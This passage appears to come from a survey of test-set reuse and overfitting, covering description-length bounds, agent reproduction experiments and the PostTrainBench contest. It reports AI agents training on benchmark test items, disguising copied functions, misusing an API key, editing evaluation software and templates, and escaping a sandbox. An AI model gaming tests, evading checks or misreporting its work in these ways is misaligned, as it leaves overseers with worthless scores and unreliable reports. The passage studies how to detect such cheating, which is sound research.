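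### Counting the bits in an ImageNet model

For accurate models, Arora and Zhang use a tighter formula, because an error rate near 5% varies less by chance than one near 50%. With a risk of at most $\delta$, the true error rate is no higher than the $p$ that solves

$$p = R_S[f] + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln 2 \; p(1-p)\,\left(k + \log_2(C/\delta)\right)}{n}},$$

where $C$ is the longest description allowed, here 5,000 bits.

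"Rip van Winkle's Razor" applies its method to two image classifiers, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-264, tested on 50,000 ImageNet images. It reports "top-5" error rates, which count an answer as right if the correct category is among the model's five best guesses. It counts English text at either 1 bit per character, an estimate of how far good compression can shrink it, or 10 bits per word, enough for a controlled vocabulary of 875 words. It turns equations and network designs into diagrams and counts the bits needed to list their parts and connections.

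They also did the calculation with and without AlexNet's methods. AlexNet is the network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012. Its developers had built it using the 2010 contest data, so the 2012 test may not have influenced its procedures for preparing images. If so, the referee may already know them.

| How they counted | ResNet-152 (measured error 4.49%) | DenseNet-264 (measured error 5.29%) |
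|---|---|---|
| Per character, AlexNet's methods free | 426 bits, true error at most 7.39% | 362 bits, at most 8.08% |
| Per word, AlexNet's methods free | 556 bits, at most 7.89% | 454 bits, at most 8.47% |
| Per character, everything counted | 729 bits, at most 8.49% | 741 bits, at most 9.55% |
| Per word, everything counted | 1,032 bits, at most 9.49% | 980 bits, at most 10.35% |

These bounds are useful even though researchers have tried 10 to 100 million models on the test, by an estimate that Arora quotes. The general theory of adaptive queries gives no useful bound for that many models. The bounds here are still too wide to confirm that ResNet-152 is better than DenseNet-264, since the two differ by only 0.8 points.

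The bit counts are also fairly imprecise. In the talk, Arora described a smaller network, ResNet-34, in 190 words and put the length at about 2,500 bits, more than twice the highest count for ResNet-152. At 2,500 bits, ResNet-152's margin would grow from 2.9 points to about 9. Researchers who wanted to use the razor in their field would have to agree on how to count bits before anyone submitted a result.

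Arora and Zhang think the method is mainly useful in fields where nobody can collect a second test set, for example because the data record stock prices or another one-time event.

### Explorer, compressor and reproducer

No real referee has slept since 2012. An AI agent comes closer, because a fresh copy knows nothing about an earlier copy's work except what is in its prompt. Bertran, Roth and Wu used this in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* to turn the thought experiment into a real one. Claude Opus played three roles:

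1. The explorer improves a training script by hill climbing. It sees the validation score of each version but not the validation items. Every version that sets a new best score becomes a checkpoint.
2. The compressor reads the explorer's logs, results and best script, and writes a prompt of at most 64 or 32 tokens. Software cuts off anything beyond that.
3. The reproducer gets the prompt and the training data. It writes its own script and trains a model without ever seeing a validation score.

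The compressor could revise its prompt up to four times, after one agent compared it with the explorer's code and another tried to write a program from it. The resulting prompts were very terse. One for a language model begins "12L 768 6h128 rope", where "12L" means twelve layers.

The researchers call this output compression. They counted a checkpoint as reproduced if the new model's validation score was no more than 5% worse than the explorer's, in relative terms. These are the results for 32-token prompts:

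| Task | Validation items | Checkpoints | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting high incomes from census data | 50,000 | 4 | 4 |
| Classifying synthetic gene-expression data | 20,000 | 4 | 4 |
| Judging sentiment in film reviews (SST-2) | 20,000 | 4 | 4 |
| Classifying images (CIFAR-10) | 5,000 | 8 | 7 |
| Classifying images (ImageNet) | 25,000 | 7 | 5 |
| Removing noise from images (CIFAR-100) | 5,000 | 5 | 5 |
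| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | 5,000 | 4 | 4 |
| Predicting text (WikiText-103) | 5 million tokens | 5 | 5 |

That makes 38 of 41, and prompts of 64 tokens gave the same counts. The explorers' scores on a separate holdout also stayed close to their validation scores on all eight tasks, so hundreds of rounds of hill climbing caused no visible overfitting.

The researchers compressed one language-model recipe with about 30 unusual choices into prompts ranging from 64 tokens down to 4, and gave each prompt to five reproducers. Performance held at 16 tokens and fell sharply at 8, where the compressor had to leave out the batch size and two details of the network's design. On the six tasks where the researchers tried giving no prompt, reproducers did about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the later gains must have come from the prompts.

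The 5% allowance is generous, though. On the sentiment task, reproducers without a prompt averaged 91.1% on the holdout, and the best models in the study reached about 94%. The relative gap is a little over 3%, so an empty prompt would probably have passed. It would probably have passed on the census task too, where the figures are 79.2% and about 82%. The eight successes on these two tasks are therefore weak evidence that the prompts accounted for the gains. The gene-expression task provides stronger evidence, because an empty prompt gave 61.8% and the search reached about 75%.

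A limit of $B$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ allows at most about $V^{B+1}$ prompts, which gives a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{(B+1)\ln V + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For a 32-token description and a vocabulary of 100,000, the bound is about 20 points with 5,000 test items and 6 points with 50,000. Bertran and colleagues call the bound loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely, while the compressor writes in a narrow technical shorthand. The bound also covers only the reproducer's model. If the explorer's model scores the same, that suggests the explorer's method was simple, but it proves nothing about the accuracy of the explorer's model on new items. A developer who wants the guarantee can release the reproduced model instead of the original.

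### One bit for each query

The same team also narrowed the channel at the other end, by limiting what the explorer could learn. In this input compression, the explorer receives a single bit for each version, in a variant of Blum and Hardt's Ladder:

1. Before the search, the operator fixes a maximum number of queries and a maximum number of improvements.
2. The explorer submits a version, and the program computes its validation score.
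3. If the score beats the best so far, the program stores the version as the new best and answers "improved".
4. Otherwise it answers "not improved".
5. The search ends when either maximum is reached.

The original Ladder displays a rounded score, whereas here the explorer learns only that one version beat another.

With 50 queries, everything the explorer learns about the validation set is a string of at most 50 yes-or-no answers. The first answer is always "improved", because there is nothing to beat yet. By the $j$-th improvement, the history depends only on which of the other 49 positions hold the remaining $j-1$ improvements, so there are at most $N_j = \binom{49}{j-1}$ histories. Each leads to one model, whichever items are in the validation set. If the operator accepts a total risk of 5% and divides it equally among seven improvements, the margin at the $j$-th is

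$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j \cdot 7/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

The first improvement has only one possible history, so the logarithm is $\ln 280$, or 5.6, and with $n = 5{,}000$ items the margin is $\sqrt{5.6/10{,}000}$, about 2.4 points. The seventh improvement has $\binom{49}{6}$ possible histories, about 14 million, which raises the logarithm to 22.1 and the margin to 4.7 points, slightly less than double the first margin.

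With 10,000 items, the margin at the seventh improvement would be 3.3 points, whereas exact scores allowed only six versions at a margin of 5 points. But the guarantee covers only the versions that set a record, and some of those records may be luck, because the program reports "improved" however small the difference.

Explorers with one-bit feedback matched or slightly beat those with full scores on the holdout of all eight tasks, in three runs of each kind per task. Apparently most of the useful information in a score was whether it had gone up. For the five classification tasks, the researchers also calculated tighter margins that account for high accuracy, as Arora and Zhang do. These margins ranged from 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the differences between validation and holdout, at most 1.9 points, stayed within them. The intervals for some early and late versions did not overlap, which confirms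 that the later ones were better.

### When agents trained on the validation items

A criterion that nearly every result passes is useful only if overfitted results fail it. To produce overfitted results, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers the validation items with their answers and told them that their "SOLE OBJECTIVE" was to maximize the validation score. The researchers also made overfitting easier on several tasks, for example by cutting CIFAR-10's validation set from 5,000 images to 200 and mislabeling a tenth of those.

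The explorers trained on the validation items. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the holdout score. The compressor then wrote prompts of up to 128 tokens, and reproducers without access to the validation items used those prompts to try to match the scores. A result counted as suspect if the explorer's validation score was more than 5% better than the reproducer's.

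| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitted checkpoints | 38 | 0 |
| Other checkpoints | 6 | 58 |

Catching all 38 checkpoints was largely to be expected, because a reproducer without access to the validation items should do about as well as the explorer does on new items. If the explorer's scores on old and new items differ by more than 10%, an alarm set at 5% will nearly always go off. A developer with a holdout could have found the same 38 checkpoints by checking it, so the method is most valuable where no holdout exists.

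The false alarms matter more in ordinary use, where overfitting is presumably rarer. If 50 of 1,000 claimed gains were overfitted and the error rates stayed the same, the method would flag those 50 and about 89 genuine ones, so only 36% of the flagged gains would be overfitted.

Training on the validation items is also the crudest form of test targeting. The experiment did not test subtler forms, such as probing a leaderboard or gaining one point by choosing whichever of many versions scored highest by luck. A gain that small would go undetected because it falls within the 5% allowance.

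### Rival explanations for mild overfitting

Reused tests stayed informative for ImageNet, as a rebuilt test showed, and in the Kaggle contests that Roelofs and colleagues studied. One of several explanations is that short descriptions are enough to reproduce the results.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Because the models are so similar, each additional one adds less risk of a large error than the union bound assumes, as with hidden variants on a fixed test. For 50,000 items and a margin of one point, the union bound allows about 257,000 models fixed in advance, and taking similarity into account allows about four times as many. If the models also make independent mistakes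 on the images that are not easy for all of them, the number rises to 100 million.

Arora and Zhang object that this last assumption is hard to verify. The fourfold gain does not depend on it, but neither figure is of much use once developers react to exact scores, because the number of possible versions then grows quickly. Mania and colleagues prove a better bound for that case if a small set of models can represent all these versions, but they could measure similarity only among existing models.

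Another explanation is that many tests have more than two possible answers per question. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that, in the worst case, the number of queries an attacker needs to reach a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later derived the largest possible effect.

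ImageNet's 1,000 classes protect it from overfitting less than one might expect, because a good classifier can usually narrow an image down to a few candidates. Feldman and colleagues' best attack exploited this and gained about 3 points with 5,000 queries. On 50,000 yes-or-no labels, the voting attack from the Kaggle contests would gain about 10 points. The number of classes also can't explain why the explorers did not overfit on tasks with only two classes, such as the census and sentiment tasks.

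The worst-case theory assumes a developer who remembers every score and uses it perfectly. In *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Zrnic and Hardt (2019) describe two more limited kinds of developer, or analyst. A "progressive" analyst has a recency bias, so the influence of old results shrinks by a factor $\lambda$ at each step. A "conservative" analyst has an anchoring bias and gives less and less weight to new results. For a fixed degree of either bias, the error grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of queries.

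How much protection forgetting gives depends strongly on $\lambda$. In the bound for progressive analysts, the required number of items is proportional to

$$K(\lambda) = \frac{\ln\left(1/(1-\lambda)\right)}{\ln(1/\lambda)},$$

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. It is 1 for an analyst who keeps half of the old influence at each step, about 22 for one who keeps 90%, and about 458 for one who keeps 99%. Arora and Zhang call the hypothesis untestable, since nobody can measure how much a research community has forgotten. With agents, an operator could test it by deleting old results from the agent's notes. It is unlikely to explain why the explorers did not overfit, because they kept a table of every result and a written log of every round.

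Mania and colleagues expect the full explanation to combine several of these. Similarity and description length may be partly the same thing, because short recipes made from the same familiar parts will usually produce similar models. Description length is practical because a developer can check it for a single result without knowing how anyone searched.

### Memorized tests, leaked datasets and long recipes

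A short description is weak evidence against overfitting if whoever carries it out already knows the test. For example, the instruction "Use ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base" would reproduce a perfect score on HumanEval, but that model can recite 96% of the benchmark's items.

Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that memory from pretraining would bypass both of their bottlenecks. They give two reasons to doubt that it did: the explorers improved gradually instead of starting with their best model, and the reproducers did worse with very short prompts. Neither reason rules out partial memory, and the researchers say that only data newer than the agent's training would settle the question. But on most tasks the agent had little opportunity to use remembered answers, because it wrote a script that trained a separate model and would have had to put the answers in the code.

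Arora and Zhang's definition excludes memorized tests. A referee who fell asleep before HumanEval existed would not know of ERNIE, so the description would have to include everything needed to build it, even its training data. But no current language model can serve as this referee, because all of them were trained on years of research that used the familiar benchmarks. One of the successful CIFAR-10 prompts asks for a "VGG-style CNN with BatchNorm", and the sleeping referee would not understand "BatchNorm". Explaining the term would add only about 100 bits, so knowledge from earlier research probably matters less than memorized answers would, and it hardly matters on the synthetic gene data.

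A phrase can also name a leaked dataset. "Add QA-base to the training data" fits into 32 tokens, yet it would have brought in the paraphrased GPQA items that ended up in Soofi S. The sleeping referee would not know a dataset that appeared after the test, so the description would have to contain its full text. In practice, Bertran and colleagues kept leaked datasets out by giving the reproducer only the supplied training data and a list of permitted software. They also banned pretrained models on tasks such as ImageNet, where the models' own training data might include validation items.

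However, both approaches leave the supplied training data out of the description's length. If that data contains copies of test items, as CIFAR-100's training set does, even the shortest possible description will reproduce the inflated score, so checking for overlap between the training and test data is still necessary.

A method that produces real improvement may need a long description. Suppose a team improves a speech recogniser by adding the correct pronunciation of 10,000 place names from an atlas. The gain carries over to new recordings, but the list would not fit in a 32-token prompt. Under the theory, a short description limits overfitting, but a long one does not show whether a method overfits. Bertran and colleagues partly accept this. They attribute the three failures on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 to details missing from the prompts, but they give no rule for how long a prompt to allow.

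Arora and Zhang allow a description of any length, but the margin grows with the square root of the length, so a description four times as long needs about four times as many test items to keep the same margin. Small benchmarks have too few items for the bound to be useful. On the 1,000 mathematics problems, even ResNet-152's 426 bits would give a margin of 39 points by the simple formula. For a test of that size, only the experiment of rerunning the method is useful.

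Such a rerun would also expose the advantage of the team that wrote practice problems on the 126 topics its model had failed. Specifying 126 topics out of 1,000 takes about 540 bits, which is more than the shortest count for ResNet-152's whole method. A 32-token prompt could hardly hold the list, so the reproducer would have to request practice problems in competition mathematics generally. The reproducer's model would then practise topics whether or not the test covered them, so any gain would no longer favour the tested topics.

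### Rerunning a claimed gain in a clean workspace

When a research agent reports an improvement, its operator can have a fresh agent reproduce it from a short prompt. This takes a few training runs, compared with hundreds for the search. The operator should choose the prompt length before the search begins and have a separate agent write the prompt. A person or a program should check the prompt for names of datasets and pretrained models before the fresh agent receives it.

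The new workspace should contain the training data, an empty script and the permitted software. It should have no internet access, or the reproducer may download the test. In the experiments by Bertran and colleagues, the reproducer's directory did not include the file with the scoring function, so the reproducer could not have called it even if it had ignored its instructions. It was also not allowed to try different random seeds or settings, and had to stop after three attempts.

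A better yardstick than the 5% allowance is the share of the gain that survives. The operator runs a few reproducers with an empty prompt and a few with the real one, and calculates

$$\frac{A_{\text{prompt}} - A_{\text{empty}}}{A_{\text{claimed}} - A_{\text{empty}}}.$$

On the sentiment task, an empty prompt scores 91.1% and the claimed score is 94.3%. A reproduced score of 93.5% would preserve three-quarters of that gain. A score of 91.5% would still pass the 5% rule, although it would preserve only an eighth of the gain. Several runs are necessary because random initial weights alone can change a score by more than the gain being measured.

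If most of the gain disappears, the operator can double the length of the prompt and try again, reading what the compressor adds each time. If it adds a batch size or layer width, that is an ordinary part of a recipe. If the score returns only when the prompt includes answers to particular test items, or rules that fit just a few of them, the operator has found the test targeting.

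## Judging by rules and intent

An operator who finds test answers in a research agent's recipe has to discard the score, whether or not the agent did anything wrong. Whether it did depends on what the operator had allowed and, in many people's view, on whether the agent knew what it was doing. Contest organisers have long made such rulings about people and now also make them about AI agents, sometimes with another AI agent as the judge.

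### A contest in training models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do post-training, the stage of development that turns a base model into a useful assistant. Each agent gets one small base model, one benchmark, internet access and ten hours on a single H100 processor. A full set is 28 runs, one for each combination of four base models and seven benchmarks, and the leading agents completed the set three times.

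The agent's instructions are to reach the highest score it can. It may not train on the benchmark's test data ("neither questions, nor answers"), change the evaluation script or its templates, or fine-tune any model except the one it received. It also may not ask anyone for advice. Otherwise, it is free to choose its data and methods. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the versions post-trained by the models' developers. A later conference version of *PostTrainBench* gives 27.9% for the best agent.

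The agent may run the evaluation script as often as it likes, and the script runs the benchmark itself, so the agent can choose between versions by their test scores. In one published run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained a model for the programming test HumanEval and checked successive versions on 150 of the test's 164 problems. The score on those problems rose from 28.7% to 37.3%. Rank and colleagues call the final test set "held-out", but only in the sense that agents may not train on it. Even an agent that follows every rule may therefore get a score that is somewhat too high.

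### What the judge looks for

A separate agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex, reads the code from each run. Following instructions that describe the code's author as a student, it checks whether the student trained on benchmark data or used a forbidden model. If it finds a violation, the run receives the base model's score.

The judge should accept code that only views the test questions, uses them for evaluation, or trains on similar datasets that don't overlap with the benchmark. It should reject any training on benchmark data, including training on the questions with different answers or on the answers alone. It should also reject cases where it cannot determine whether the training data overlaps with the benchmark.

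The rule on unclear cases puts the burden of proof on the agent, but the instruction for the final verdict does not. Under that instruction, the judge should report no contamination if the arguments against it outweigh the arguments for it. Suppose an agent trained on a coding dataset of unknown origin, and the judge thinks overlap with HumanEval is possible but unlikely. The judge should flag the run under the rule on unclear cases but pass it under the verdict instruction, so two careful judges who agree on the facts could reach different verdicts.

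The judge's instructions don't address what the agent knew or wanted, and they don't cover every restriction. Some of the benchmarks use an OpenAI model as grader, so the agent has a key to OpenAI's service, and a notice forbids using the key for anything but the evaluation script. GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged this restriction about two and a half hours into one run. After several more hours of failed training, it used the key to generate training examples anyway. Rank and colleagues think the notice was probably no longer in the text the agent could see. The judge's two questions don't cover this violation, because the agent used neither test data nor a forbidden base model.

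The paper says the judge may flag clean runs or miss violations, but it gives no error rates. One wrong flag can lower an agent's overall score by about half a point. For example, on BFCL, which tests whether a model can call software functions correctly, a very successful run scores around 90%, while the base models average 1.5%. An agent with three sets of runs has 12 runs on BFCL, so one wrong flag can lower its BFCL average by about 7 points. The resulting half-point loss overall is larger than the 0.2-point gap between second and third place, although both agents' scores varied by more than 0.2 points between sets of runs.

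Several contestants also come from the same family of models as the judge. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, found that averaging judges from several providers works better than running one judge repeatedly, and that models from one family can judge very similarly. Suppose three judges each wrongly flag 5% of clean runs. A majority vote will wrongly flag 0.7% if their mistakes are independent, but 5% if they all make the same mistakes.

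### Twenty-three flags

In an extended round with newer agents, the audit produced 23 contamination flags, spread over five agents. Rank and colleagues describe four strategies:

- Loading the test as training data. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times, with a comment explaining that this was "to overfit to GPQA".
- Copying test problems into a script that supposedly generates new ones. Kimi K2.5 described its HumanEval copies as synthetic examples "exactly like HumanEval format".
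- Writing training data to match what the evaluation revealed, as Opus 4.6 did for BFCL and Kimi K2.5 for a medical test.
- Training on another dataset that contains test problems. Opus 4.6 used a public collection of coding exercises, some of them derived from HumanEval.

Opus 4.6 received 12 flags in 84 runs, the most of any agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro received none, and GPT-5.3 Codex had only one that the researchers considered substantive. Because Opus 4.6 also had the highest score, the researchers suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways around the rules.

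The counts do little to support this. Opus 4.6 was flagged in one run in seven. Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 each completed only one set of 28 runs, so four flags would give either model the same rate. Kimi K2.5 broke rules on four different benchmarks, so its rate was probably at least that high, and its average score was only 10.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall with no flags.

The benchmark may matter as much as the agent. The judge flagged eight of Opus 4.6's 12 HumanEval runs, but only four of its runs on other benchmarks, or about 6%. One reason may be that derivatives of HumanEval's problems are common in public coding data, though some of the flagged HumanEval runs involved plain copying. Rank and colleagues also note that Opus 4.6 had no contaminated runs for one of the four base models, and they suspect that it chose where to cheat. But if the 12 flags had been spread at random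 across its runs, there would still have been about a 9% chance that at least one base model had none.

### Data written to match failed items

Opus 4.6 identified, by sample number, the BFCL items its model had failed and generated training examples aimed at those patterns of failure. Kimi K2.5 read the evaluation files of HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, to learn how common each theme was and what the grading criteria rewarded, then wrote training data to match. Rank and colleagues list both as contamination.

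The judge's rules don't plainly forbid either practice. An agent may view the questions and train on similar, non-overlapping data. The rules do forbid training on parts of the benchmark data, which might cover Kimi K2.5's use of the grading criteria. But a new example that shares only a type of error with a test item contains no part of that item. The agent's own instructions forbid it to use test data "for training", and reading a failed item to decide what to train on is arguably such a use. But they also invite the agent to run the evaluation freely, and developers usually run evaluations to see what went wrong.

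How close this comes to copying depends on the data. Suppose a model fails an item that asks for the weather in three named cities, because the function needs a list and the model supplies only one city. The agent could respond with any of the following:

- 500 examples of functions that take lists, on all sorts of subjects
- 20 examples of weather requests that name several cities
- the same request with one city changed

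The 500 varied examples teach a skill that many new items also require, but the request with one city changed is little more than a paraphrase of the test item. Even the varied examples give the model an advantage on the test, because their topic came from a test item the model failed. The same is true of the practice problems the team wrote on failed mathematics topics.

Kimi K2.5's work on HealthBench used both the share of each theme in the test and the grading criteria. Matching the theme shares is mostly preparation for the task, because they describe the test's general make-up. The grading criteria show what graders look for in particular conversations, and the version used here had only 245 conversations.

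*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists 44 practices that can make a result misleading or impossible to check. It defines contamination as any influence of test-set information on a model's development. That definition covers writing data for failed items, and also choosing between versions by the test score, which Rank and colleagues permit. The listed practice closest to what Opus 4.6 did is "whack-a-mole", in which developers watch for specific failures and fine-tune them away. The paper classes it as misreporting, apparently because developers do it without telling anyone.

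### Whether holding the test out would have helped

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, classify leaks by the precautions that fail to stop them. They distinguish five types:

| Type | What reaches the system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | A test item in any form | The training data includes a translated test question |
| Derivative | The source from which someone wrote the item | The training data includes the published case reports behind a private medical test |
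| Temporal | The outcome that the item asks about | A model "predicts" a discovery made before its training ended |
| Distributional | The pattern that the items share | A model knows the template of a new word problem |
| Acquired | The answer, during the evaluation itself | An agent finds the benchmark on the web |

Angulo and colleagues separate direct from derivative leaks by asking whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. A translated test question is a direct leak, because nobody can translate a question they have never seen. The case reports are a derivative leak, because they were public before anyone wrote the test, so a private benchmark would not have kept them out of the training data. The researchers conclude that a private test set protects only against direct leaks.

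This test classifies most of the contest's cases without regard to motive. Loading GPQA, copying HumanEval problems and training on a collection that contains those problems are direct leaks, because each puts test items into the training data. Data written to match failed items is harder to classify. Holding the benchmark out would have prevented it, because Opus 4.6 could not have read the failures. But the training data contained only examples of the patterns behind the failed items, not the items themselves. It could count as a direct leak because the data was based on test failures, or as distributional because the model learned from new examples of the same patterns.

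The answer also depends on whose score we are judging. For the small model, a copied test item is a direct leak. But the contest ranks the agents, and the agent obtained the item during its own evaluation, so for the agent the copy looks like an acquired leak.

The classification leaves out interference with grading. In an early trial of the contest, a Codex agent edited the evaluation software to inflate its scores. Angulo and colleagues would call this "grader gaming", because the agent changed only the scoring and learned nothing about the answers. An operator therefore needs separate rules to protect the answers and the grader.

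### A labelled copy and a mislabelled file

In one script, Opus 4.6 labeled its training data with the comment "EXACT BFCL sample 69 and 70 prompts with correct answers". In another case, it copied test functions and added "_custom" to their names, but kept their logic, descriptions and test cases. Rank and colleagues interpret the new names as an attempt to obscure the copying.

An n-gram check would still have caught these copies because the descriptions were unchanged, but a filter that searched for function names would have missed them. Opus 4.5 wrote such a filter in the published HumanEval run to keep test problems out of its training data. Programmers often rename a function when they adapt it, so the new names alone prove little. They look more suspicious here because nothing else about the functions had changed.

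GPT-5.1 Codex Max obtained BFCL's test items differently. It trained three of the four base models on the dataset's "train" subset on Hugging Face, which contains the evaluation data. Rank and colleagues say that the agent often failed to recognise what the file was, yet they call this a "consistent reward hacking pattern". They use "reward hacking" for any way of raising the score other than improving the model. The developers of Soofi S made the same mistake when they trusted a "train" label on GPQA.

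If the agent believed the label, it broke the rule without knowing it, but its scores on those runs were still worthless. The paper's most striking success came from the same agent on the same benchmark, BFCL, where Gemma-3-4B reached 89%, compared with 67% for the version Google post-trained. That result holds up only if the judge was right to pass the run.

Some agents were open about what they had done. After repeated failures, Kimi K2.5 submitted a model that its developer had already post-trained, which the rules forbade, and admitted it in a note in the script. Gemini 3 Pro had trained a model with the wrong chat template, the format that marks who is speaking in a conversation. It then edited the model's configuration so that the evaluation script would use a different template, and mentioned this in its final message. The rules prohibited changes to the evaluation script and the template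 files but did not mention the model's configuration. According to the changelog on the *PostTrainBench* website, the organisers later reran the affected runs of five agents that had edited the chat template, which corrected the scores without anyone having to decide who was to blame.

### What intent can tell an operator

If a reviewer finds that an agent disguised one instance of copying, they have reason to distrust the rest of its record. The PetFinder winners, for example, took care to keep their score believable. After an honest mistake, the reviewer can correct the affected result and has less reason to search everything else.

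Intent also helps show who should fix the problem. If an agent trained on a mislabelled file, the operator can add the file to a list of forbidden data, and the host can correct the label. If the agent knew the rule and copied the test anyway, a better label would not help, and the operator would have to restrict the agent's access to the test items.

The strongest reason to care about intent is that it helps predict what an agent will do next. An agent misled by a wrong label should stop using the file once somebody corrects the label, while an agent that was looking for the answers may find them elsewhere. An operator can test for this difference without a theory of machine minds by running the task again and stating plainly what the file contains. In the case of the OpenAI key, the operator could repeat the restriction every hour. If the violations stop, the agent had probably forgotten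 the restriction.

Such experiments are necessary because an agent's behaviour depends partly on its instructions. After the early trials, in which one agent edited the evaluation software and another downloaded a finished model, Rank and colleagues rewrote the prompts and introduced the judge. METR (2026) also cautions, in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that prompts can influence how often a model cheats. A violation rate measured under one set of instructions therefore only roughly predicts the rate under another.

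### Why validity does not depend on intent

A leak makes a score unreliable whether it was deliberate or not. OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified without having to show that anyone had deliberately trained on its problems. METR's definition of cheating likewise leaves out the model's motives. It covers exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment and using strategies that the task disallows.

METR still had to decide how to score the runs in which it caught cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol had extracted hidden source code that revealed an expected answer, and had used intermediate submissions to expose hidden tests. METR detected cheating by this model more often than by any other public model it had evaluated in the same software, and says its measurement depends heavily on how it treats these attempts. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its score is 70% if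 the evaluator counts the cheating runs as successes, 50% if it counts them as failures and 62.5% if it drops them. Counting them as failures assumes that the agent could not have solved any of those tasks honestly. The contest's penalty has the same weakness, since a flagged run gets the base model's score even if most of the improvement was real.

It is also hard to infer intent from the type of practice. Leech and colleagues mark 26 of the 44 practices in their catalogue as "plausibly" accidental, including 8 of the 10 forms of contamination. One of the two exceptions is training on rephrased test data, but the Soofi S leak consisted of paraphrases, so even this can happen by accident. Leech and colleagues list what can go wrong and don't claim to know how common any of it is.

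An agent's own words are better evidence, but they can also be misleading. "Exactly like HumanEval format" could describe copied test problems or new problems in the same layout, and only a comparison with the test can show which. GPT-5.1 Codex Max's early note about the OpenAI key shows that it understood the restriction when it wrote the note, but not that it still remembered the restriction hours later. In some cases the record itself may be false. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and broke into another company's systems. Angulo and colleagues report that the transcripts had been altered, and that accounts differ on whether the attack reached an answer key or was aimed at the scorer.

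Relying on comments also creates a bad incentive, because a judge will more easily catch an agent that labels its copies than one that doesn't. If developers discard or retrain the flagged agents, they may end up with agents that copy as much as before but write fewer comments.

Even without the question of intent, people disagree about how to apply the categories. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders use a codebook, fixed in advance, to record what benchmark reports and papers disclosed about contamination and testing conditions. They measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. In its simple form,

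$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the coders agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Over 29 documents, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 for the various questions, with a median of 0.21. When a single coder repeated the work, the two passes agreed at 0.84. A coder could therefore apply the codebook consistently, but two coders applied it differently. They disagreed mostly about when a question applied to a document, and less about what the document said.

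Kappa can be low even when coders usually agree. If both coders answer "no" for 90% of documents, they will agree on 82% by chance, so actual agreement on 86% gives a kappa of only 0.22. Angulo and colleagues therefore also used a measure that is less affected when one answer dominates. Of the five questions on which no answer dominated, three reached the threshold the team had set in advance. The question about acquired leaks was one of the two that fell short. This is a problem for anyone judging agents, because acquired leaks are the type that agents cause by their own actions.

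The coders were assessing what documents disclosed, so these figures don't measure disagreement about misconduct. But reviewers judging an agent have to decide whether a category applies and also infer what the agent knew, which gives them one more thing to disagree about.

### A written rule and a duty to disclose

An agent working alone for ten hours cannot ask about unclear cases, so the operator has to settle them beforehand. For training data based on failed items, the operator could let the agent practise any skill that it can describe without referring to a particular item. The agent could then practise "functions that take lists" but not "sample 69 with another city". It should not use the wording, values or answers of a test item. If there is a separate development set, the agent should read failures only from that set.

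The rule also needs a default for data of unknown origin, such as excluding it. The agent and the judge should receive the same text. In the contest, the judge had to treat unclear overlap as a violation, but the agents' instructions did not mention this, so an agent could lose its score under a rule it had never seen. The harness can repeat the rule before every training run, in case it is no longer in the agent's context.

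Disclosure covers the cases that the rule's author did not foresee. Leech and colleagues consider the argument that poor reporting is the only fundamental fault, since readers who knew everything that had been done could in theory allow for it. They reply that the record of a modern training run is too large for readers to analyse. A short form is more practical. The one that Angulo and colleagues propose has four fields:

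- the groups of items tested
- the effort spent on getting the best performance out of the system
- the precautions against contamination
- whether anyone has regenerated the test items

It accepts "unknown" as an answer, so an agent that cannot trace a dataset doesn't have to call it clean. Only 13% of the documents in their audit reported how much effort went into getting the best performance, and none addressed all five types of leak.

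In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) asks people who publish rankings to follow the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, leakage checks, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the benchmark.

A duty to disclose works only if the agent loses less by disclosing than by concealing. An agent that reports a doubtful choice should lose at most the affected score, which the operator can often repair with a rerun. The operator also cannot rely on the agent's report alone. Angulo and colleagues do not count an instruction such as "do not look for the answers" as a precaution, because it depends on the tested system obeying it. The harness should therefore keep its own log, which the agent cannot edit, of every file the agent opens and every dataset it downloads. If the log shows that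 the agent opened a test file and the agent's report omits this, the operator has evidence of a broken rule without guessing what the agent intended.

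## Research agents that search against a validation score

Even when an agent breaks no rules, part of its gain can be luck. Several research groups have measured how much of the gain disappears on items the agent has not used, and their results range from almost none to nearly all of it.

### The gap on MLE-bench

MLE-bench consists of 75 past Kaggle competitions. An agent receives the training data and a task description, writes and runs code, and submits predictions for a hidden test set. It wins a medal if its test score would have ranked high enough among the human entrants.

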